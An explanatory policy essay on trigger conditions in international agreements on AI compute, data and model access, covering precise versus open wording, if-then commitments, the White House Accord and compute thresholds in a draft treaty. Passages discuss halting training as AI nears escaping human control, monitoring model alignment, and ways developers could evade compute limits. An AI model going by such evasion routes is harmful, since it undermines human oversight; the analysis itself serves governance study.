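# Trigger conditions in international agreements on AI compute, data and model access

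## What a trigger condition is and which AI agreements would need one

A trigger condition is an event or state of affairs that starts, changes or ends a duty under an agreement. Many international agreements contain duties that apply only when such a condition is met. Countries in an oil-sharing scheme, for example, have to share oil only during a shortage, and states on a shared river may have to release extra water in a drought.

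An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) would need trigger conditions if its members promised to lend each other computing power in an emergency, or to stop training a model that turned out to be dangerous. No known binding multilateral agreement yet allocates the resources behind frontier AI, but many proposals centre on commitments that would apply only if a condition were met.

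Many useful agreements need no trigger. A promise to meet twice a year, or to publish safety tests for every new model, applies from the day the agreement enters into force. Drafters add a trigger when a duty is too burdensome to apply all the time. Few governments would give away a tenth of their computing capacity permanently, but some might promise to do so if a specified event occurred, as a form of insurance.

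### One clause, written three ways

The example that follows is invented. Suppose several states promise each other computing time in case one of them loses its supply, perhaps because an exporter cuts off chips or an earthquake destroys data centres. The drafters could write:

> If a member's AI computing capacity, metered at the data centres in Annex A, averages less than 70 per cent of its previous twelve-month average for any 30 days, every other member shall lend that member 2 per cent of its own capacity until the borrower's 30-day average is back above 85 per cent of that twelve-month average.

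A trigger clause has five parts, and this example includes four of them. The indicator is the quantity or event that the clause refers to (metered capacity). The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the duty applies (70 per cent). The consequence is what the parties must then do (lend 2 per cent), and the duration is how long they must do it (until the average passes 85 per cent). The missing part is the determination, which is the formal decision that the condition has been met, together with the rule for making that decision. A real text would name who reads the meters and announces the result.

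Even the numerical test leaves a gap if it doesn't specify whether borrowed capacity counts towards the borrower's average. Suppose a member with 100,000 chips in service drops to 65,000, and three partners with 400,000 chips each lend it 8,000 apiece, or 24,000 in all. If the borrowed chips count, the member now has 89,000 and meets the 85 per cent test, so the loan ends and the member falls back to 65,000. The drafters would have to exclude borrowed capacity explicitly.

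Still, this is a precise trigger: the text fixes the condition so that applying it takes little judgement, usually by giving a number and a method of measuring it. The same promise could rest on an open trigger, a condition in general words that someone must interpret when the case arises:

> If a member suffers a serious disruption in its supply of AI computing capacity, the other members shall give it adequate assistance for as long as the disruption lasts.

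Whoever decides what "serious" means now sets the threshold, case by case, so the determination carries much more of the weight. Or the parties could agree on the principle and negotiate the condition after they have concluded the main agreement, which makes it a deferred trigger:

> Members shall lend each other AI computing capacity in supply emergencies. Within two years of this agreement entering into force, they shall negotiate the conditions that start and end this duty.

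States did roughly this for the sharing of pathogen samples in the 2025 pandemic agreement. A single clause can also combine the methods, using a number to set when the duty starts and a general phrase to set when it ends.

### Sharing, restraint and exit

The computing-time clause contains a sharing trigger, a condition that obliges a party to supply compute, data, access to a model, or money. A restraint trigger obliges a party to limit, report or halt AI development. When an exit condition is met, a limit relaxes, a party may withdraw, or the whole agreement ends.

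A single sentence often contains both a restraint trigger and an exit condition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. One of these, a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk" until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Both the risk level and the exit condition are open triggers that somebody would have to interpret.

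States have different incentives under sharing and restraint agreements. A state that asks for computing time wants the trigger to be met, and it holds most of the facts about its own shortage. A sharing trigger is therefore prone to false alarms, in which the condition is met although the parties' purpose does not call for the duty. A state whose company is training a powerful model usually wants the trigger not to be met, and the company holds the facts. This makes a restraint trigger more prone to missed cases, in which the purpose calls for the duty but the condition is not met.

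### The resources and who controls them

Developers train and run frontier models on specialised AI chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" is the computing power these chips supply. The usual measure of a training run's compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP as carrying systemic risk. One chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need nearly 800 years to reach that figure, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month.

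Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it is physical. Scholefield and colleagues quote Girish Sastry and colleagues, who call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can find a large data centre, a supplier can refuse to sell chips, and anyone with access can count them. Training data (the text, images and other material a model learns from) is much less suited to treaties. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who say there is no objective or standard way to measure its amount and quality, so a clause promising "a fair share of training data" would have no obvious indicator.

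A state or company can give access to a finished model by letting others send requests through an interface, while the model stays on the provider's machines, or by handing over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The provider can close an interface when a duty to share ends. It cannot reliably take back weights once someone has copied them, so once a sharing duty delivers weights, the access it gives has no real end. If a developer publishes a model's weights for everyone, a trigger for sharing that model is of little use. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

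A state can only promise access to what it controls, and most states control little of the compute, data and models used in AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Every other government has to govern models from companies that it "cannot license or tax". Such a government could still promise money, or time in data centres on its territory, but those data centres may also depend on a foreign licence.

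On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026), the rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. If Malaysia joined the invented agreement above, the chips it relied on to keep its promise would need a US licence unless they belonged to an exempt company. That exemption may become less useful, because President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

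The United States has more to promise, but private companies own its frontier models and the data centres that train them. Washington can withhold chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Washington would probably need new legislation to order a company to give computing time to a foreign government.

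The companies also cannot simply make the promises themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat an agreement among rival laboratories to slow development as a restriction of output. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, agreements among competitors whose sole purpose is to restrict output are illegal regardless of their effects, and the firm doubts that a safety motive would make one legal. A restraint trigger that binds several American companies therefore seems to need the government as mediator, legislator or party.

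### If-then commitments

AI policy writers call a restraint trigger an "if-then commitment", a phrase that comes from a policy paper Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They recommended that AI companies set out in advance the safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their systems. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed that developers coordinate pauses based on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

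An if-then agreement is attractive because people who disagree about the risk can sign the same text. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away expects the condition never to be met and gives up nothing by signing, while someone who expects it next year gets a rule in time. This works only while both sides believe that the condition tracks the danger, so the choice of indicator matters more than how elegant the if-then structure is.

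In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed making the idea a duty between states. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, would decide what counted as too close. The nonprofit also suggested that developers could go on building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a level it took from nuclear reactors.

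That trigger has a threshold but no working indicator, because there is no accepted way to measure the yearly probability of losing control of an AI system. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's own institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Delegating the question is defensible, since someone has to answer it, but the proposal leaves the hardest part of the trigger to bodies that don't yet know how to do it.

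The fuller version, which Scholefield and colleagues published in March 2025, has two stages. Models whose training compute reaches a set threshold first come under strict oversight (the lowest threshold in each proposal they reviewed ranged from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP). Auditors then examine the models and the developer's security and management, and an international network of safety institutes may pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable. Strict oversight therefore has a precise trigger, while the pause has an open one that a named body applies.

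### What exists at the end of 2026

The if-then form has since appeared in proposals for AI companies to slow their own work. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then a global arrangement with inspections. Anthropic committed only to the first step. For the second, Holland & Knight sketch an if-then checkpoint in which a model that shows capability X, such as breaking into software at a given rate of success, must pass certifications Y and Z before its developer continues. The sketch does not define X, Y or Z.

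On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards, according to Business Standard. The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. As a result, the companies will hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement. These deadlines are fixed dates and do not depend on a test result or level of compute.

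An executive order issued the same day in September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's official language, and gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms mean the same thing until Congress changes the law. The proposal was due in late November. The order does not require anyone to publish it, and no text seems to have appeared by early December. A new definition could matter a good deal for triggers, because if a duty begins when someone trains a "super intelligence", the definition determines which systems trigger it.

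The main development between governments is the contact between Washington and Beijing. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session in November.

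The channel is the part that most clearly needs a trigger. A duty to warn the other side of a "serious incident" is an open restraint trigger of the reporting kind, and neither government seems to have published a definition of "serious".

A second example comes from Shenzhen, where, Bessent said afterwards, Trump and Xi agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the terms used above, the understanding has an indicator, a consequence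 and a threshold, the undefined word "major", but no determination. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi. KJZZ's report found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The guardrails would therefore be a deferred arrangement, if the leaders have agreed on enough to count as an arrangement.

None of this allocates resources. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

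Outside the two leading countries, there are many rules on general-purpose AI, but most are not binding. Schwab and colleagues mapped these rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings, so it can measure an indicator but cannot trigger a consequence.

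The most ambitious plan for a wider agreement is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November for leaders to agree at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control, openness about risks (with incident reporting), independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Incident reporting most obviously needs a trigger. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, few people know what form the compact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

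American approval may be hard to get. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. If that position holds, the compact's drafters would have to let an existing body or the governments themselves interpret any open trigger.

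## The costs of precise and of open wording

Negotiators who want a precise trigger do most of the work before they sign. They have to choose an indicator, agree on a threshold and think through the cases in which that threshold would produce the wrong result. With an open trigger they can sign sooner, but someone has to do the same work later, when a case arises and one of the parties may be in trouble. Economists and lawyers have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in domestic law, private contracts and trade.

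### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a precise provision a rule and an open one a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on reckless driving is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards.

He separates this from the question of detail. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can a judge's reasoning in applying a standard. People often complain that rules cover cases they shouldn't (false alarms) and miss cases they should cover (missed cases), but they tend to be comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. The computing-time clause from the previous section could make exceptions for planned maintenance and for chips awaiting replacement. It would still be a rule, but it would produce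 fewer false alarms and take more work to draft.

Kaplow chooses between rules and standards mainly by how often the law will apply. Drafters work out the content of a rule once, whereas people have to work out what a standard means each time it comes up. Rules therefore suit law that applies often to similar cases, such as income tax. Standards suit rare and varied cases, because lawmakers writing rules for them would spend effort on situations that never occur.

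This test should count how often people consult a trigger when they plan, as well as how often an emergency sets it off. The computing-time clause might apply once in a decade, or never, so if only emergencies counted, precise wording would not seem worth months of argument about metering. But members of a lending scheme would consult the clause every year, when they decide how much spare capacity to keep and what to promise their own customers. A data-centre operator that may have to give up 2 per cent of its capacity can write that figure into its contracts, which would be hard to do with a duty to give "adequate assistance".

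This benefit depends on people knowing what the trigger is. The US government reviews some frontier models under a framework it keeps largely secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep their detailed test benchmarks classified but publish a simpler screen based on computing power or capability. Developers would then at least know whether a review applied to them.

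Precise wording is also faster to apply, though a numerical threshold can take longer to reach than expected. If a member's capacity has been steady and then falls overnight to 65 per cent, its 30-day average drops below 70 per cent only on the 26th day. After a total loss of capacity, it does so on the tenth. Once the average falls below 70 per cent, the loan is due without a conference to discuss whether the disruption is serious.

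A precise trigger also settles the terms before any member urgently needs help. Under open wording, a member that has lost its chips must persuade the others that its trouble is "serious", and they can ask for something in return for agreeing, perhaps a trade concession or a vote elsewhere. The lenders also know more than the borrower about how much lending would hurt them, so they can exaggerate the harm. A borrower that expects this treatment will value the promise less and will probably spend more on its own reserves, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing.

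### Why drafters leave gaps

Vague agreements are common despite these advantages of precision. One explanation is that detailed wording costs money to write. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi model parties who pay for each contingency and action they describe. The parties stop adding detail when another sentence would cost more than it is worth.

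The resulting contract can be incomplete in two ways. It can be rigid, so that the duty stays the same when circumstances call for different treatment, or it can leave discretion by not fully specifying what a party must do. The precise computing-time clause is rigid because each partner lends 2 per cent whether the borrower lost its chips to an earthquake or sold them. The version that promises "adequate assistance" leaves discretion.

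Henrik Horn, Maggi and Robert Staiger applied the same idea to trade in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (2010). Their model helps explain why governments bind their tariffs in detail but leave many domestic policies much freer. There are so many domestic policies that a treaty covering them all would be very expensive to write. However, a government that can't raise a tariff may be able to protect the same industry with a subsidy. Similarly, a lender of computing time could supply the promised 2 per cent on its oldest chips, or over a connection too slow for training, unless the agreement also ruled those options out.

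Both models assume that the parties know what could happen and that the only difficulty is writing it down. That is reasonable for earthquakes and export bans, but much less so for the ways a future AI system might become dangerous. The models therefore probably make precise restraint triggers look easier to write than they are.

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), by Robert Scott and George Triantis, adds the cost of disputes. A vague term is cheaper to draft but costs more if the parties end up in court. That can be a good bargain, because the parties always pay for drafting and most contracts never reach a court. The judge will also know things that the drafters could only guess. However, the paper is about commercial contracts, and companies can usually count on a court to hear the case. States often can't, so the later expense is harder to predict. A government that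 signs an open text may not mind, since it gets credit for the agreement now and a later government has to deal with any dispute.

The length of an agreement matters too. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) starts from the common view that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they have more to lose by cheating and agreements are easier to enforce. But they'll also live with the terms for longer, which gives each state more reason to hold out for better ones. If the computing-time agreement lasts two years, few governments will fight over whether to lend 2 or 3 per cent, but they might fight for years if it lasts thirty. Fearon's argument implies that precise terms are harder to agree on in longer agreements, at least where those terms decide how much each state contributes.

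### A break-even calculation

The numbers that follow are invented. They show how the costs interact and are not estimates of what any AI agreement would cost.

Suppose the computing-time agreement lasts ten years. Writing the precise clause costs 30 million dollars more than writing the open one, counting experts, meters and a later start. The meters produce a false alarm once in twenty years on average, and each false alarm costs the lenders 40 million dollars. The expected cost of false alarms over ten years is therefore 20 million dollars.

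A real emergency costs the borrower 1 million dollars a day and would last another 200 days after the meters would normally register it. The meters miss one emergency in five, for example because the chips may be running while a software licence prevents their use. Each missed emergency costs 200 million dollars, so the expected loss from missed cases is 40 million dollars per emergency.

Under the open clause, the members always reach the right answer eventually, but their argument delays the loan by 90 days compared with the meters. The delay costs 90 million and the argument itself costs 10 million, for a total of 100 million per emergency.

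Let $D$ be the extra drafting cost, $A$ the expected cost of false alarms, $m$ the share of emergencies the meters miss, $M$ the loss in a missed case, $L$ the loss from dispute and delay, and $n$ the number of real emergencies in ten years. The precise clause costs $D + A + nmM$ and the open clause costs $nL$. The two are equal when

$$n^{*} = \frac{D + A}{L - mM} = \frac{30 + 20}{100 - 40} \approx 0.83$$

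The precise clause is cheaper if the members expect more than about 0.83 emergencies in ten years, or one every twelve years. If an emergency cost 10 million dollars a day, with everything else unchanged, the break-even point would fall to about one emergency a century. Frequency matters in Kaplow's argument because it multiplies the savings from a rule, so a precise trigger that rarely applies can still be worth writing if it saves enough each time.

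The result is much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others:

| Change to the invented numbers | Break-even point (emergencies in ten years) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.83 |
| Extra drafting cost doubles to 60 million | 1.33 |
| False alarms are twice as frequent | 1.17 |
| Under the open clause, members wrongly refuse one valid request in ten | 0.70 |
| The meters miss 40 per cent of emergencies instead of 20 | 2.50 |
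| The dispute delays the loan by 45 days instead of 90 | 3.33 |
| The dispute delays the loan by 30 days | None: the open clause is always cheaper |

Doubling the drafting cost moves the break-even point by about half an emergency, while halving the delay quadruples the break-even point, because delay and missed cases are both in the formula's denominator. On average, a borrower goes without help for 40 days per emergency (a fifth of 200) under the precise clause and 90 days under the open one. Once those two figures are close, no realistic number of emergencies will make up for the drafting cost.

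The same numbers can illustrate Fearon's point. If the agreement lasts twenty years and the drafting cost stays at 30 million, the precise clause breaks even at one emergency every seventeen years. If the longer term makes the parties bargain so hard that the drafting cost doubles, the break-even rate returns to one every twelve years, and the longer term no longer gives the precise clause an advantage.

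For a lending scheme, a meter would plausibly catch most emergencies. Restraint triggers are harder to assess because nobody can say what share of dangerous AI models a given FLOP threshold or test would miss. A guess of 20 per cent would be no better founded than a guess of 60, and at 60 per cent the open clause is the better choice in this model however high the stakes are. The model also treats harm as a steady daily loss, which makes little sense for a danger that might be irreversible after one day.

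### Obligation, precision and delegation

The comparison so far rests on the assumptions that both clauses bind the parties and that somebody will interpret the open one, but either assumption can be false. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three qualities of an agreement. Obligation is the extent to which a commitment legally binds the parties, precision is the extent to which the text makes clear what they must do, and delegation is the extent to which they authorize a third party to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

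In the computing-time clause, the words "shall lend" create the obligation, and the 70 per cent threshold and the metering rule make it precise. The clause involves no delegation because it does not provide for a determination.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War declaration on security and human rights, is moderately precise but explicitly non-binding. European competition law began with binding rules that were mostly vague. These rules worked because the European courts had authority to interpret them and, with the Commission and Council, gradually built a detailed body of law.

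An open trigger is weakest in a treaty that binds its parties but gives nobody the authority to interpret its terms. Abbott and colleagues observe that courts and similar bodies are uncommon in most areas of international relations, so the states governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. No legislature can overrule a self-serving reading. In the computing-time agreement, the lenders would decide whether the borrower's problem was serious enough to oblige them to lend.

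Barbara Koremenos has the best data on how often states provide for someone to interpret their agreements. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling matters because scholars otherwise tend to study famous treaties. In earlier work on a smaller sample, she found that only about half of the agreements had any provision for settling disputes.

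Koremenos treats imprecise wording as one of several ways to make an agreement flexible, along with escape clauses, reservations and a limited duration. She argues that states choose among them to fit the problem, and that a limited duration suits uncertainty about the future, while vague language is more useful when the parties disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens. If she is right, drafters who worry mainly about how fast AI will change could write a precise trigger that expires instead of an open one. Her data record what states put in their agreements, however, so they cannot show whether an open trigger worked in a crisis. Her sample also comes from the Treaty Series, which registers binding agreements, so it excludes non-binding texts such as the Helsinki Final Act and most existing international texts on AI.

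*The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision partly substitutes for delegation, because a more precise text may leave a third party less to decide. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for clear and specific definitions of each offence because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority. Its reported opposition to new AI oversight bodies in the G20 would suggest the same reluctance to delegate. A government that wants no body to interpret "unacceptable risk" has a good reason to accept the drawbacks of a numerical threshold.

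Rival governments have a further reason to prefer precise wording. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring trust. A warning sign can be shared only if both governments would recognise it independently, and it is hard to see how they could do that with "unacceptable risk" unless they trust the same interpreter.

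A precise trigger is not necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues compare a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with a sign saying "drive slowly". If motorists normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, the vague sign slows them down more. Likewise, a member that has lost a quarter of its capacity gets no help under a 70 per cent threshold, although its partners might well have called that loss a serious disruption.

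Drafters can also use both kinds of wording in one clause. European competition law prohibited price fixing by name, because its drafters could identify that conduct in advance, and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition. The computing-time clause could similarly require a loan when the meters show a fall below 70 per cent, or when the members agree that some other disruption is equally serious. In the invented calculation, emergencies that the meters do not detect would go through the slower open route, at a cost of 100 million each instead of 200 million. The break-even point against a purely open clause would fall from 0.83 to about 0.63 if the extra words added nothing to the cost of negotiation. They might add a good deal, because a lender that accepted the number to avoid discretion would face it again.

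### The wording of the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 lists its measures in some detail but does not oblige anyone to adopt them. It sets out four layers of control. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

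The verbs are much weaker than the list, since the signatories only "believe each company should implement" these layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, is by someone who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It says a government lawyer there would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The pact uses "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

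That reading is a little too harsh. The Accord's closing lines, which The Tribune also quotes, say that the companies "are committed to doing this", and even a voluntary promise can have legal effects at home. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interviewed in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), said that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a company's failure to keep a public commitment as a deceptive practice. He called this the main enforcement mechanism he knew of. It might allow an American agency to bring a case against an American company, but it gives foreign governments no way to enforce the promise.

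The Accord is also less precise than a list of four layers suggests. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and proposes no way to measure them. Business Standard reported that it names no common auditor or testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Trade Commission could easily check whether a company had hired an external auditor by the end of December, as the companies have since promised, but it would have great difficulty proving that internal controls weren't "robust" because the Accord doesn't define the term.

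Most of the Accord consists of standing duties that need no trigger. The closest thing to a trigger is the expectation that a company will fix any issues its teams and auditors identify. The text sets no threshold for an "issue" and doesn't require training or deployment to stop in the meantime. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, while other questions of frontier governance remain open. Loose wording has some merit at that stage, because the six companies do different things (Nvidia mainly sells chips) and would need different controls.

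Earlier voluntary commitments, which AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, were more specific about when they applied. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the commitments that mention particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It also stated that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

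The scope of the commitments depends on what the "current" frontier means, even though the text names specific models. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model since. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already released, and a company could release the second most powerful model in the world without the commitments applying. Both readings also lack a way to measure whether one model is more powerful "overall" than another. Because the commitments were voluntary, a court was unlikely to have to decide between the readings.

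### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats sometimes choose unclear wording on purpose and call it constructive ambiguity. The best-known case is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because "the" is missing before "territories", Israel could read the text as allowing a partial withdrawal, while Arab governments read it as requiring a complete one. The French text better supports the Arab reading. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, which it could hardly have done with clearer wording.

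Abbott and colleagues regard vague treaty language as usually a deliberate choice rather than a drafting failure. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) examines why states, companies and activists often prefer softer arrangements, including less precise ones, to fully binding and precise law. Soft terms are easier to agree on and let governments keep more of their independence. They also let the parties begin to cooperate before they understand the problem, which is a strong argument for using them in AI agreements, where a technical definition can go out of date within a year. Drafters can also avoid having to settle disputes that may never arise.

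One objection to ambiguous wording is that it only postpones the dispute. More than half a century after the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242, governments still disagree about what it requires. Some readers will also take vague wording as a sign that the parties never meant to be bound. According to the US State Department's manual, commitments in very general terms, with no criteria for performance, frequently reflect an intention not to be bound.

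Vague wording does more harm in a trigger than in most other clauses. A vague preamble or duty to negotiate can sit in a treaty for years without doing much harm. But a trigger sets when the parties should act, so if they postpone the argument about its meaning, they will have it just when they need the answer. If the trigger is "extraordinary drought", they will be arguing over the phrase when the river is low and neither side has water to spare.

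The recent "Paris call for AI safety and security" has this problem. Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have backed it. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies committed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down their systems when things go wrong, to prevent "cascading systemic risks". It is unclear how anyone would enforce this, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed.

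Rival companies and six governments probably would not have endorsed a shutdown promise with narrower wording. But a company in the middle of an incident, with paying customers on the system, may decide for itself that the risk is not yet cascading. The signatories could make this less likely, without agreeing on a definition, by naming someone else to decide and setting a deadline. In the invented lending example, if a body could always decide within 30 days, the open clause would cost less than the numerical one, however often emergencies occurred.

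## What a limit on AI development can be tied to

The invented lending clause can use metered capacity as its indicator because its parties worry about a shortage of computing power, which can be measured directly. The parties to a restraint agreement worry about dangerous models, and nobody can measure danger directly, so they have to pick something they can measure and hope that it rises with the risk. The candidates are training compute, the number of chips a party holds, the share of compute used to make models more capable, test results, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, and accidents.

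### Training compute

A training-compute trigger is based on the number of operations, in FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Its great advantage is that developers can estimate the total before a run begins, so a treaty can stop the run before the model exists. The total also rises roughly with the cost of the run, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check it.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Larger training runs usually produce more capable models, but Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who stress that this is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. With better data or algorithms, a developer can get a better model from fewer operations. Developers also improve models after the main training run, through further training (post-training) or by letting the finished model work longer on each question, which doesn't add to the training total.

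The rules for counting operations affect how easily a developer can evade a limit. A developer could do its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and claim that each operation counts as only half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) closes that loophole by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer could also split one long run into several short ones, so a treaty needs a rule for adding them up.

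Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a model on the outputs of another that took more compute to train, and the new model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used for the original. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about seven months to an American lead of roughly eight months.

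### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, and the post-training limit is mainly meant to stop them from substantially upgrading those models. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval in advance and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

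A run at the proposed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about a million dollars, which is little by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that these numbers have a weak basis, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI system that could do AI research unaided. The draft agreement therefore relies on two risky assumptions. The first is that $10^{24}$ FLOP is too little to train either one with the methods available when the agreement begins. The second is that any illicit research after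 that date won't let someone build a superintelligence with $10^{22}$ FLOP, the lower threshold, at which monitoring starts.

Companies use relationships called scaling laws to predict a large model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text, from small experiments. No one can reliably infer from that loss whether the model will be able to design a weapon or run a laboratory. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are currently changing.

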